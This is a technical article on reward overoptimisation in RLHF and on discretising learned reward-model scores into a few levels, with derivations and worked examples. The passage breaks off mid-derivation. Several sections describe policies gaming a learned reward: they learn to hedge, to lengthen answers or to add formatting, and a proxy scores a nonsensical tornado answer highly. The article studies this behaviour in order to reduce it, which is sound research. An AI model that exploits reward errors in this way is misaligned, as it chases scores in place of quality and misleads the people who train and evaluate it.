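# Discretising learned reward models to resist overoptimisation in reinforcement learning from human feedback

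## What is a learned reward, and how does optimising it go wrong?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The score is a real number, so two answers almost never tie, even when most people would call them equally good. Discretising a reward model means replacing its scores with a few levels, so that answers of about the same quality get the same reward.

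In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that the extra precision of a continuous score is harmful because a language model can learn to pursue higher scores that don't reflect better quality. To judge that claim, readers need to know where the scores come from and how training uses them.

### From preference pairs to a score

A standard version of the recipe appears in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by hired labellers. Labellers then ranked four to nine model answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. The reward model was a copy of the fine-tuned language model, with the last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and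 a response $y$.

The link between the pairs and the number is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians use to rate players from match results. It gives the probability that response $y_1$ beats response $y_2$ as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Equal scores give each side a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 0.1 gives the higher-scoring side a chance of about 52.5%, and a gap of 1 about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed winners as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log P$ over all the pairs.

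Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, list the assumptions needed for this formula to describe human labelling. They are that every response has a fixed true utility, that each annotator adds a personal bias to each response's utility and picks the response with the larger total, and that the differences between those biases follow a logistic distribution. On this reading, the randomness in the labels is disagreement between people. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

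The Bradley-Terry loss requires a winner and a loser for each comparison, so an annotator who finds two answers equally good can't record a tie. The model can still represent a tie if many people compare the same two equally good answers, because the wins would split evenly and the best-fitting scores would be equal. But reward modelling rarely gets that many comparisons of the same pair. Sun and colleagues note that a typical dataset holds about half as many comparisons as responses, so each response is compared only once, with one other response.

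*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows how a single comparison can distort a learned reward. In its example, three options have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and the dataset compares the first with the second a thousand times but the first with the third only once. The first option wins that single comparison with probability 0.73 and loses it with probability 0.27. Either way, the loss is smallest when the fitted gap between the two is infinite, so if the first option loses, the third appears to be the best of all. If the two options were truly tied, the fitted gap would still be infinite, and either option would be equally likely to come out ahead. A neural network computes all its scores from shared weights, so in practice the gaps stay finite. But when two scores are equal the loss still has a slope, and the update pushes them apart in favour of whichever answer the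 annotator happened to choose. The error comes from having finite data and would vanish with unlimited comparisons, as Zhu and colleagues also show for their simple setting.

Training also doesn't fix the zero point of the scores. Adding the same number to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the differences between those scores unchanged, so the preference probabilities don't change either. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) defines two reward functions as equivalent if they differ by a function of the prompt alone, and shows that equivalent rewards produce the same preference probabilities and the same optimal policy. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) uses the same definition. OpenAI chose a zero point by shifting the scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged 0. A score of 4 therefore means little on its own, and a score that is high for one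 prompt may be poor for another, so scores have to be sorted into levels separately for each prompt.

### From the score to a policy

The language model in training is the policy: for each prompt, a probability distribution over responses. Reinforcement learning raises the policy's expected score, minus a charge for moving away from the model as it stood before this stage, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

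$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes them than the reference policy did. It is zero when the two agree. The weight $\beta$ sets the price, and a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy follow the reward further. Zhu and colleagues give the exact solution, which in this notation reads

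$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Any difference between two scores, however small, affects the probabilities, but a constant added to every score for the prompt cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one.

No one can compute this solution directly for a language model, so training approaches it in steps. A common algorithm for the steps is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older algorithm, PPO, trains an additional network, about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO gets the estimate from the policy's own samples. It draws a group of $G$ responses to one prompt (64 in DeepSeek's runs), scores each of them, and computes for response $i$ the advantage

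$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

A positive advantage raises the probability of every token in the response and a negative one lowers it, within a limit on the size of each update. The KL penalty is a separate term in the loss, so it doesn't change the advantages.

Subtracting the mean usefully removes the arbitrary zero point, but dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale, which can exaggerate small differences. Four equally good answers with scores of 1.00, 1.02, 1.04 and 1.06 get advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Four answers that range from terrible to excellent, with scores of 1, 3, 5 and 7, get exactly the same advantages. With continuous scores, a group of near-ties can therefore influence training as strongly as a group with large differences in quality. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human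 Feedback* (2025) describes the bias for right-or-wrong rewards: when nearly all the answers in a group are correct, or nearly all are wrong, the standard deviation is small and the advantages grow.

### The gold-reward experiment

By 2022, people who trained models this way had often seen the answers stop improving, or get worse, while the reward model's score kept rising. This is called overoptimisation. It was hard to measure properly because that meant paying people to judge answers at every stage of many training runs.

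Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense of human labels by treating a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, as the ground truth. In each pair of answers, they always labelled the one with the higher gold score as the winner. From 100,000 such comparisons (a tenth held back for testing) they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies, with no KL penalty in most runs, and recorded the gold score during training.

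The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. For reinforcement learning, a simple curve fitted the gold score well. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, a measure of how far the policy has travelled. Then, with fitted constants $a$ and $b$,

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The formula peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. By $d=e^{a/b}$, only about 2.7 times as far out, the policy has lost everything it gained. Gao and colleagues could hold $a$ constant across proxies of all sizes, while $b$ shrank as the proxy grew, so a larger reward model delays the decline. They acknowledge that the formula can't be right very close to $d=0$, where its slope is infinite.

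They also tried picking the best of many samples by proxy score, without training the policy. In one example, the prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The top answer out of 10 samples was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The top answer out of 100 was about a tornado full of sharp debris. Its proxy score was higher, at 0.90, but its gold score fell to −0.34. Results for a single prompt are erratic (the top answer out of 30,000 samples was a pothole, whose gold score was slightly higher than the sponge's), and the smooth curve appears only in the average over many prompts.

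Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did little to prevent overoptimisation. The gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty worked much like stopping the run early. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

Gao and colleagues suspect that most of the decline in the gold score comes from answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If the proxy were just the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, some of the optimisation would go into selecting lucky noise, so the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it would never fall. A proxy might, however, learn from ordinary answers that longer is better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Discretising merges neighbouring scores, so it acts on small errors. An answer far outside the training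 data may get a score that is wrong by a wide margin, and merging close scores will not correct it.

Because the gold model is itself a reward model, the experiment cannot measure any gap between what annotators label and what people actually want. The rise and fall in the curves is also not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant gives every answer the wrong score but does no harm, because it still ranks all the answers correctly. The shape of the curve depends on which behaviour the errors favour.

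Overoptimisation remains a problem in later work. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes it to the policy drifting away from the answers the reward model was trained on, and concludes that standard RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited data. *Rubric Dropout* (August 2026) also found that quality rose and then fell as the training reward increased. Its reward came from a grader that checks answers against a written list of criteria, so the result is evidence about learned grading in general, not about Bradley-Terry scores. In a medical task, the independent measure of quality peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the training reward climbed to 72%. In a science task, quality fell 22 points from its peak.

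### Equally good answers

Viswanathan and colleagues study one source of error, which they introduce with the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Several answers are right, because the tournament has singles and doubles events, and nothing in the prompt favours one over another. They call such responses equal in utility. Formally, the true utility of a response is a whole number, and all responses to a prompt that share a number form a utility class. The number of classes may differ between prompts. This assumes that people can perceive only a limited number of grades of quality, which is plausible for the Wimbledon question and more debatable for an essay. The Bradley-Terry model doesn't assume this, so its utilities can be any real numbers.

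Skywork V1, a widely used reward model, gave the answer Novak Djokovic (men's singles) a score of −1.3, Hsieh Su-wei (women's doubles) −8.2 and Robert Farah (men's doubles) −19.3. All three won, but the scores for these correct answers span 18 points. Jack Sock, a wrong answer because he did not win, scored −18.8, half a point higher than Farah.

A discretised reward takes only a few values, ideally one for each utility class. The simplest version is 1 for a score above some threshold and 0 for a score below it. With a threshold of −17, five of the six winners that Viswanathan and colleagues tested would get the same reward, so the reward would no longer favour Djokovic over Hsieh. The sixth, Farah, would still be grouped with the wrong answers and get 0. Discretising can remove false distinctions within a class, but it can't correct an answer that the reward model has scored on the wrong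 side of the threshold.

Some tasks already have a reward of this form. A verifier is a program or model that marks a response as correct or incorrect. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a set-up in which GRPO gives a reward of 1 if the response matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. A verifier with a list of the 2019 champions would give all six winners the same reward. Continuous scores are attractive because most requests have no such list of correct answers, and because a pass mark can't separate a good answer from a great one or give credit for partial progress.

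Meaningless score differences between equally good answers don't average out over a long training run as measurement noise does, because a fixed reward model gives the same response the same score every time. If it gives slightly higher scores to answers with singles champions, or with bullet points, the policy can learn that pattern. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists response length, markdown formatting and emojis among the patterns that policies exploit.

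However, Huang and colleagues observe in the same paper that late in training a reward model often gives nearly identical scores to all the responses in a group, and they regard this as a defect. Their method includes a loss term that spreads the scores apart to give the policy a clearer signal. Their trained models improved on standard benchmarks, although this term was only one of several changes. Discretising does the opposite by erasing small differences between scores, so the case for either approach depends on whether those differences are error or information.

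## How does a coarser reward change what the policy learns?

The exact solution of KL-penalised training gives the effect of a small score difference on the policy, and so the effect of erasing it.

### The odds between two answers

The solution takes only a few lines to derive. For a single prompt, call the training objective $J(\pi)$ and write the solution in full as

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

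where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$. When this replaces $r$ in the objective, the reference policy cancels and leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves the result this way. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) has the same identity and concludes that training with the penalty amounts to moving the policy towards $\pi^*$. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* warns that this conclusion doesn't hold for runs without the penalty.

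For any two answers $a$ and $b$, $Z$ cancels from the ratio of their probabilities:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\;e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

Viswanathan and colleagues trained their policies with $\beta$ at 0.05 and at 0.01. If two equally good answers differ in score by 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of giving the higher-scoring one rather than the other by about 7.4 at $\beta=0.05$ and about 22,000 at $\beta=0.01$. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) calculate a factor of more than $10^{43}$ for the same gap at $\beta=0.001$, which they describe as a common choice. If the two scores are equal, the optimal policy keeps the reference policy's odds whatever the value of $\beta$.

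In a made-up example, a prompt has three possible answers. Answers A and B are equally good and have scores of 1.0 and 1.1, while answer C is bad and has a score of 0. The discretised reward is 1 for A and B and 0 for C.

| | A (good) | B (good) | C (bad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Continuous reward, β = 0.05 | 29% | 71% | about 0 |
| Continuous reward, β = 0.01 | 0.01% | 99.99% | about 0 |
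| Discretised reward, either β | 75% | 25% | about 0 |

Both rewards get rid of the bad answer, but the continuous reward also makes A, a good answer, less likely than it was before training. According to *Threshold-Guided Optimization for Visual Generative Models* (Bai, Lei et al., 2026), a paper about image generators, the optimal policy raises an answer's probability above its reference value only if the answer's reward exceeds $\beta\log Z$. In the example with $\beta=0.05$, this threshold is about 1.04, between the rewards of A and B. As $\beta$ shrinks, the threshold rises towards the highest reward that any answer receives, and every answer below it loses probability, including good ones. With a reward of 0 or 1, the threshold always lies between the two values, so every answer in the top class gains probability by the same factor (1.25 in the example).

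### Loss of diversity

GX-Chen and colleagues use the formula to explain mode collapse, the tendency of a trained policy to give only one or a few answers when many would be acceptable. They argue that at low $\beta$ the optimum itself is concentrated on the top-scoring answers, so even perfect training would produce the collapse that researchers often blame on poor exploration or faulty optimisation.

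*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) starts from the same formula but seems to prove the opposite. Its corollary on avoiding mode collapse states that the KL penalty leaves every answer with a non-zero probability, as long as the reference policy gave it one. Both papers are right, because an answer at odds of one to $10^{43}$ has a non-zero probability but will never turn up in a sample. The corollary therefore gives little assurance against mode collapse in practice.

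*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces mode collapse to the maximisation of expected reward, which the KL penalty does not remove and counteracts only if carefully tuned. It shows that, under idealised learning dynamics, the log-odds between two outcomes change linearly, so a small but constant advantage for one of them compounds for as long as training lasts.

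Some researchers reverse the penalty, using the forward KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$, in the hope that the policy will keep producing a wider range of answers. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO implementations may do this by accident. With the reversed penalty, the policy concentrates less sharply on the best answer. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that the other answers together keep at most $\beta(1-p)/\Delta$ of the probability, where $p$ is the reference probability of the best answer and $\Delta$ is its lead in reward. If two answers are equally likely under the reference policy, their rewards differ by 0.1 and $\beta=0.01$, the lower-scoring answer keeps at most 5%, against about 0.005% under the usual penalty. The policy still concentrates on one answer once the gap is large enough compared with $\beta$.

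Equal rewards remove this pressure, but they don't make a policy diverse if the reference policy wasn't. If the reference policy names Djokovic a hundred times as often as Hsieh, the optimum under a discretised reward does too, whatever the value of $\beta$. A continuous reward can make a rare answer more likely than a common one. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, the reference policy makes an answer with a reward of 1.0 about seven times rarer than one with a reward of 0.75. The optimum gives the better answer more probability once $\beta$ falls below about 0.13. Merging those two rewards into one class gives up that improvement, which is a loss if the gap of 0.25 reflected quality.

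In practice, equal rewards may not preserve the reference odds. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to output a random integer that is either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. Across several values of $\beta$ and several random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty collapsed to a single number. Most collapsed to 1, which was already the more likely output before training. The optimal policy for this reward would still produce both numbers, so something else in the training process must have caused the collapse.

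Their remedy starts from something close to a discretised reward. Every answer that scores above a threshold gets the same base reward, which removes the score differences among these good answers. Each good answer also gets a bonus of $\beta \log(p_c/p)$, where $p$ is its probability under the reference policy and $p_c$ is that of a chosen common answer. The bonus cancels the differences in reference probability, so the optimal policy gives all the good answers equal probability. With this reward, many runs on the task with 1 and 2 produced the two numbers about equally often.

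The method was also tested on open-ended chat prompts, with Skywork V2 as the reward model and a second reward model as an independent check. Here the threshold was an upper percentile of the scores in each batch. On the independent check, GRPO scored 1.32, while the new method scored 1.45 with the usual penalty and 1.60 with the reversed one, with standard errors of about 0.1. Only the larger gain is clearly distinguishable from noise. Because the method changes two things at once, we can't tell from this result how much of the gain came from ignoring score differences above the threshold.

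### The limit of a two-level reward

As $\beta$ goes to 0, a continuous reward with a single highest-scoring answer drives the optimum onto that answer alone. A reward of 0 or 1 has a much milder limit. Let $A$ be the probability that the reference policy gives to the top class as a whole. Dymetman shows that the optimum approaches the reference policy conditioned on the top class:

$$\pi^*(y)\;\to\;\begin{cases}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/A & \text{if } y \text{ is in the top class}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

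This distribution can be sampled without any training, by drawing answers from the reference policy and discarding those below the threshold. Of all the distributions that produce only top-class answers, it is the closest to the reference policy.

With a two-level reward, the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference policy approaches but never exceeds $-\log A$, where $A$ is the probability that a reference answer is in the top class. If one reference answer in ten is in the top class, the limit is about 2.3. A continuous reward that singles out an answer with a reference probability of one in a billion would take the optimal policy to a divergence of about 20.7. The limit matters because, in the gold-reward experiment of Gao and colleagues, true quality fell once the policy had moved too far from its starting point.

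A coarser reward also makes the exact choice of $\beta$ matter less. Dymetman calculates that $\beta=0.23$ is enough to put 90% of the optimal policy's probability in the top class when the reference policy puts 10% there. At $\beta=0.05$ the share outside the top class is about two in a hundred million, so lowering $\beta$ further changes almost nothing. With the continuous reward in the table above, the same drop from 0.05 to 0.01 reduced the probability of a good answer almost to zero.

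Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed nearly the same rule for software agents in a 2016 workshop paper. Her quantilizer ranks the available actions by a utility function and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, keeping their relative probabilities under a trusted base distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of an agent that maximises its stock market winnings and might cause a crash if its designers left crashes out of its utility function. A quantilizer makes no action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so the expected harm from anything the designers left out is also at most $1/q$ times as large.

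A policy trained to the limit on a two-level reward is a quantilizer with $q=A$, so the same guarantee applies. Suppose the reward model gives an extremely high score to a rare nonsensical answer, as the proxy did with the tornado in Gao and colleagues' riddle. Training on a continuous reward at low $\beta$ would put nearly all the probability on that answer. With a single threshold, the answer becomes at most $1/A$ times as likely as before, like everything else in the top class, so a very rare answer stays rare.

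The guarantee weakens on hard prompts. A quantilizer's designer chooses $q$, whereas $A$ depends on the threshold and on how often the reference policy clears it. If only one answer in a thousand clears the threshold, the bound allows a thousandfold increase in hidden costs. Adding levels also weakens the guarantee, because in the limit the policy keeps only the answers in the highest level, and there may be very few of them. A scheme that put the tornado in a level of its own would reward it more than any other answer and lose the protection altogether.

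Real training may also miss this limit. The derivation allows the policy to be any distribution, but a neural network can represent only some distributions. Dymetman built a toy case small enough to compute exactly. Sequences have three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence earns a reward of 1 if its first and last tokens match, as they do in 9 of the 27 possible sequences. The policy chooses each token based only on the one before it, so its choice of the last token can't depend directly on the first. The easiest way to earn the reward is to repeat a single token. At $\beta=0.2$ the trained policy put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that do so, and at $\beta=0.1$ it put 97% on one of them. The conditioned reference policy would have put about half its probability on the six rewarded sequences that don't repeat a single token, which the trained policy rarely produced.

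A language model reads its whole context, so it isn't limited in this crude way. Dymetman calls the general argument a qualitative prediction rather than a guarantee. But he also finds that at small $\beta$, even a policy that can represent the ideal distribution can still collapse, because the steep early gain in reward pulls it towards a few valid sequences. That would fit the runs that settled on a single number. Without a KL penalty, a two-level reward gives the policy no reason to prefer the reference odds, since every distribution over top-class outputs earns the same expected reward.

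### Advantages within a group

GRPO compares only a handful of sampled answers at a time, so the effect of discretising on a single update depends on which answers happen to be in the group. Suppose four equally good answers score 2.03, 2.01, 1.99 and 1.97. Their mean is 2.00 and their standard deviation is about 0.022, which gives these advantages:

| Reward | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
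| Raw scores | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| All in one class | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold at 2.0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

If all four answers fall in one class, every reward equals the mean and the advantages are zero (implementations add a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero). The group then affects the policy only through the KL penalty. This is right when the four answers are equally good, but tied groups can also stop useful learning.

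A misplaced threshold at 2.0 splits the same four answers into two false classes and raises the average size of an advantage from 0.89 with raw scores to 1. The threshold doesn't reduce the pressure because GRPO's normalisation makes the squared advantages in a group of four add up to four unless all the rewards tie. Coarser rewards can therefore only redistribute the pressure among the answers or, in a complete tie, remove it.

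Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the effective $\beta$ in the odds formula for GRPO. If the standard deviation stays fixed, dividing the reward by it has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying $\beta$ by it. A nominal $\beta$ of 0.05 therefore acts on the near-tied group like a $\beta$ of about 0.001. This is only approximate, since the standard deviation changes as the policy learns, but it suggests that a penalty that looks reasonable gives little protection against trivial score differences when a whole group is nearly tied.

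When the scores already fall into well-separated classes, discretising makes little difference. For example, if two good answers score 2.0 and 1.9 and two bad ones score 0.1 and 0.0, the raw advantages are about 1.05, 0.95, −0.95 and −1.05. Discretising the scores into two classes changes the advantages to 1, 1, −1 and −1.

Between these extremes, discretising can change the direction of an update. As an example, take a group of four of the Wimbledon answers that Viswanathan and colleagues scored with Skywork V1. Djokovic scored −1.3, Hsieh −8.2, the men's doubles champion Juan Sebastián Cabal −15.4, and Martina Hingis, a wrong answer, −21.9. The raw scores give advantages of about 1.35, 0.45, −0.48 and −1.32, so the update makes Cabal less likely although he won. With a threshold at −17, the three champions each get an advantage of 0.58 and Hingis gets −1.73. The update now favours all three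 correct answers equally and penalises the wrong one more strongly.

### Error that cancels and error that accumulates

If the reward model added an independent random error each time it scored an answer, false advantages would cancel out over many updates. Each answer in a group of equally good ones would be equally likely to score highest, so its advantage would average zero. The error would make training slower and less steady, but it wouldn't push the policy in any consistent direction.

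A fixed reward model repeats its errors. Viswanathan and colleagues write the score as a linear function of true utility plus an error term. They analyse the error with the mathematics of random variables, but specify that it is a learnable function of the prompt and the response. They are most concerned with errors that are easier to learn than quality. If answers that hedge ("possibly", "maybe") score 0.02 higher than equally good answers that don't, the hedged answers tend to get the positive advantages in every near-tied group. The policy uses the same weights for all prompts, so a push towards hedging on one prompt carries over to others. Viswanathan and colleagues saw a policy learn this habit when they trained it on a reward that partly favoured hedging.

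Updates change the policy much more when they all go in the same direction than when their directions are random. Suppose each update moves the log-odds of hedging by 0.01. Then 10,000 updates in random directions typically produce a net movement of about 1, whereas 10,000 in the same direction would produce a movement of 100 if the KL penalty didn't stop the drift first.

Some errors are the same each time a response is scored but follow no pattern across responses, such as a slightly high score for one particular essay. The policy will almost never write that exact essay again, so the error affects a single update, and across many essays such errors behave much like random noise. A short answer such as "Novak Djokovic" can recur hundreds of times during training, so the error in its score accumulates. The formula for the optimum counts every error in full, so it overstates the harm from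 errors on responses that rarely recur in training.

Discretising removes the incentive to hedge when the hedged and plain versions of an answer fall in the same class. A 0.02 bonus for hedging then has no effect on the reward, however often it recurs. But near a threshold, the same bonus can move an answer into a higher class. Suppose equally good plain answers have scores spread evenly between 1.9 and 2.1, and the threshold is 2.0. Half the plain answers pass. Hedging raises every score by 0.02, so 60% of the hedged answers pass and the policy still has an incentive to hedge. If the threshold were 1.0, every answer would pass with or without hedging, so hedging would not increase the reward.

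The position of the thresholds therefore matters more than the number of levels. If scores were spread evenly, rounding them to the nearest whole number would leave the average incentive to hedge unchanged, because most answers would gain nothing from the bonus but a few would gain a full point. Discretising reduces the incentive only if the thresholds fall where there are few answers, which requires the scores to form clusters.

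Discretising does not remove reward model errors that move an answer across a threshold. With the threshold at −17, for example, the optimal policy stops giving Robert Farah as an answer as $\beta$ goes to 0. Wrong answers above a threshold also remain, in the same proportion as under the reference policy. If 80% of the reference policy's answers in the top class are good, a policy trained to the limit on the two-level reward gives good answers 80% of the time, and lowering $\beta$ further will not improve that. A continuous reward could do better if its scores within the top class were informative about quality, but it would do worse if they mostly reflected hedging.

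## What has been proved about coarse and noisy rewards?

Viswanathan and colleagues separately measure how many real differences discretising loses and how many false ones it removes. They prove that a well-placed threshold removes more false differences than real ones, though the result depends a good deal on their assumptions about the reward model's errors.

### Two measures in place of accuracy

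Benchmarks usually rate a reward model by its accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it gives the preferred answer the higher score. If every comparison has a winner, the benchmark never compares equally good answers, so a reward model can have nearly perfect accuracy and still give them widely different scores.

Viswanathan and colleagues propose two measures instead. Both compare two responses to the same prompt, $a$ and $b$, with true utilities $u(a)$ and $u(b)$. Both also need a tolerance $\epsilon$, the score gap up to which two responses count as tied. Discriminative ability is the probability that a better response outscores a worse one by more than the tolerance:

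$$D(\epsilon)=P\left(r(a)-r(b)>\epsilon \mid u(a)>u(b)\right)$$

Specificity is the probability that two equally good responses score within the tolerance of each other:

$$S(\epsilon)=P\left(|r(a)-r(b)|\le\epsilon \mid u(a)=u(b)\right)$$

Specificity, $S(\epsilon)$, is the share of equal pairs in which the reward model correctly finds no difference, and oversensitivity is $1-S(\epsilon)$. A wider tolerance $\epsilon$ raises specificity but lowers discriminative ability, because more real differences also count as ties.

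The two measures are related to accuracy in a simple way. Suppose accuracy covers all pairs, including the equal ones, and a pair counts as correct when the scores stand in the same relation as the utilities (higher, lower or equal). Sorting the pairs into equal and unequal ones gives

$$\text{accuracy}=P(\text{equal})\,S(0)+P(\text{unequal})\,D(0)$$

Continuous scores almost never tie, so $S(0)$ is zero and the first term disappears. If 40% of the pairs are equal, a reward model that orders every unequal pair correctly has an accuracy of 60%. The same model would score 100% on a test that leaves out the equal pairs.

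The Wimbledon question illustrates both measures. Six of the answers name 2019 champions, and two (Jack Sock and Martina Hingis) are wrong. Twelve pairs therefore contain one right and one wrong answer. The other 16 pairs are equal, 15 of them between champions and one between the two wrong answers. Skywork V1 orders 10 of the 12 unequal pairs correctly, a discriminative ability of 83.3%. At least one of the two failures involves Robert Farah, who scored half a point below Sock. Viswanathan and colleagues put the specificity at 25%, which would be 4 of the 16 equal pairs.

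No tolerance would work for these scores. Djokovic and Hsieh, both champions, are 6.9 points apart, while Juan Sebastián Cabal, also a champion, is 3.4 points ahead of Sock. A tolerance wide enough to tie Djokovic and Hsieh would therefore also tie Cabal and Sock. The threshold at −17 does better because it depends on where the scores lie, not only on how far apart they are. Specificity rises to 11 of 16, or 69%, and discriminative ability stays at 10 of 12, because Farah, the one champion below the threshold, now ties with both wrong answers. However, choosing −17 requires already knowing which answers are right.

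In the theory, the true gap between classes is known, and the tolerance is a fraction of it. The gap is unknown for real reward models, so in their experiments Viswanathan and colleagues rescale the scores for each prompt and set the tolerance at a tenth of the spread. They chose this value because it gave the unprocessed scores their best results in most settings.

### Bounded error

The theory begins with a simple model of how a score arises. For a given prompt,

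$$r(a)=s\,u(a)+d+\eta(a)$$

where $s$ is the score gap between adjacent utility classes, $d$ is an arbitrary offset and $\eta(a)$ is the error. True utility has just two values, 0 for a bad answer and 1 for a good one. In the first version of the model, the error is equally likely to fall anywhere between $-s/2$ and $s/2$. The scores of the two classes then fill neighbouring ranges that meet but don't overlap, so every good answer outscores every bad one.

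Both measures follow from the difference between two independent errors. Divide all scores by $s$, so that the class gap is 1. The difference $t$ between two errors then lies between −1 and 1, and its probability density is a triangle, $1-|t|$, with its peak at zero. A good answer leads a bad one by $1+t$. The lead falls short of the tolerance when $t$ is below $\epsilon-1$, which cuts off a corner of the triangle with area $\epsilon^2/2$. For two equally good answers the score gap is $|t|$, and it exceeds the tolerance in two corners with a combined area of $(1-\epsilon)^2$. Hence

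$$D(\epsilon)=1-\frac{\epsilon^2}{2},\qquad S(\epsilon)=1-(1-\epsilon)^2=\epsilon(2-\epsilon)$$

| Tolerance, as a fraction of the class gap | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 19% | 59.3% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 75% | 81.3% |
| 2/3 | 77.8% | 88.9% | 83.3% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 75% |

The top row shows a reward model that ranks perfectly and is as oversensitive as possible. Widening the tolerance raises the raw scores' average on the two measures to a maximum of 5/6, at $\epsilon=2/3$.

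Every good answer scores above a threshold halfway between the two class averages, and every bad answer scores below it, so the discretised reward is 1 for all the good answers and 0 for all the bad ones. Both measures are therefore 100% at any tolerance below 1.

Viswanathan and colleagues also calculate what happens when the threshold is elsewhere. If it lies at a distance $x$ from the centre of a class, again as a fraction of the class gap, it gives different rewards to two members of that class with probability

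$$\max\left(0,\ \tfrac12-2x^2\right)$$

A threshold through the middle of a class splits half of that class's pairs, while one midway between the classes, 1/2 from each centre, splits none. A threshold that is too high by a tenth of the distance between the centres fails 10% of the good answers, which lowers discriminative ability to 90% and splits 18% of the pairs of good answers. If half the equal pairs are good and half are bad, the threshold can be off by about 18% of that distance before the average of discriminative ability and the share of equal pairs left unsplit drops below 5/6, which raw scores reach with the best tolerance.

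The bounded model assumes that the two classes never overlap, which guarantees that a threshold can separate them. The Wimbledon scores violate this assumption, since Farah scores below Sock. The model is still enough to prove the main point, that perfect ranking is compatible with extreme oversensitivity.

### Normally distributed error

In an appendix, Viswanathan and colleagues replace the bounded error with a normally distributed one. This error is unbounded, so some bad answers outscore good ones and no threshold separates the classes perfectly. The result depends on the signal-to-noise ratio $\rho=s/\sigma$, where $s$ is the class gap and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of scores within a class, which they assume is the same for both classes.

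The difference between two independent normal errors has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\,\sigma$. Write $\Phi(z)$ for the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below $z$. For the raw scores, with the tolerance as a fraction of the class gap,

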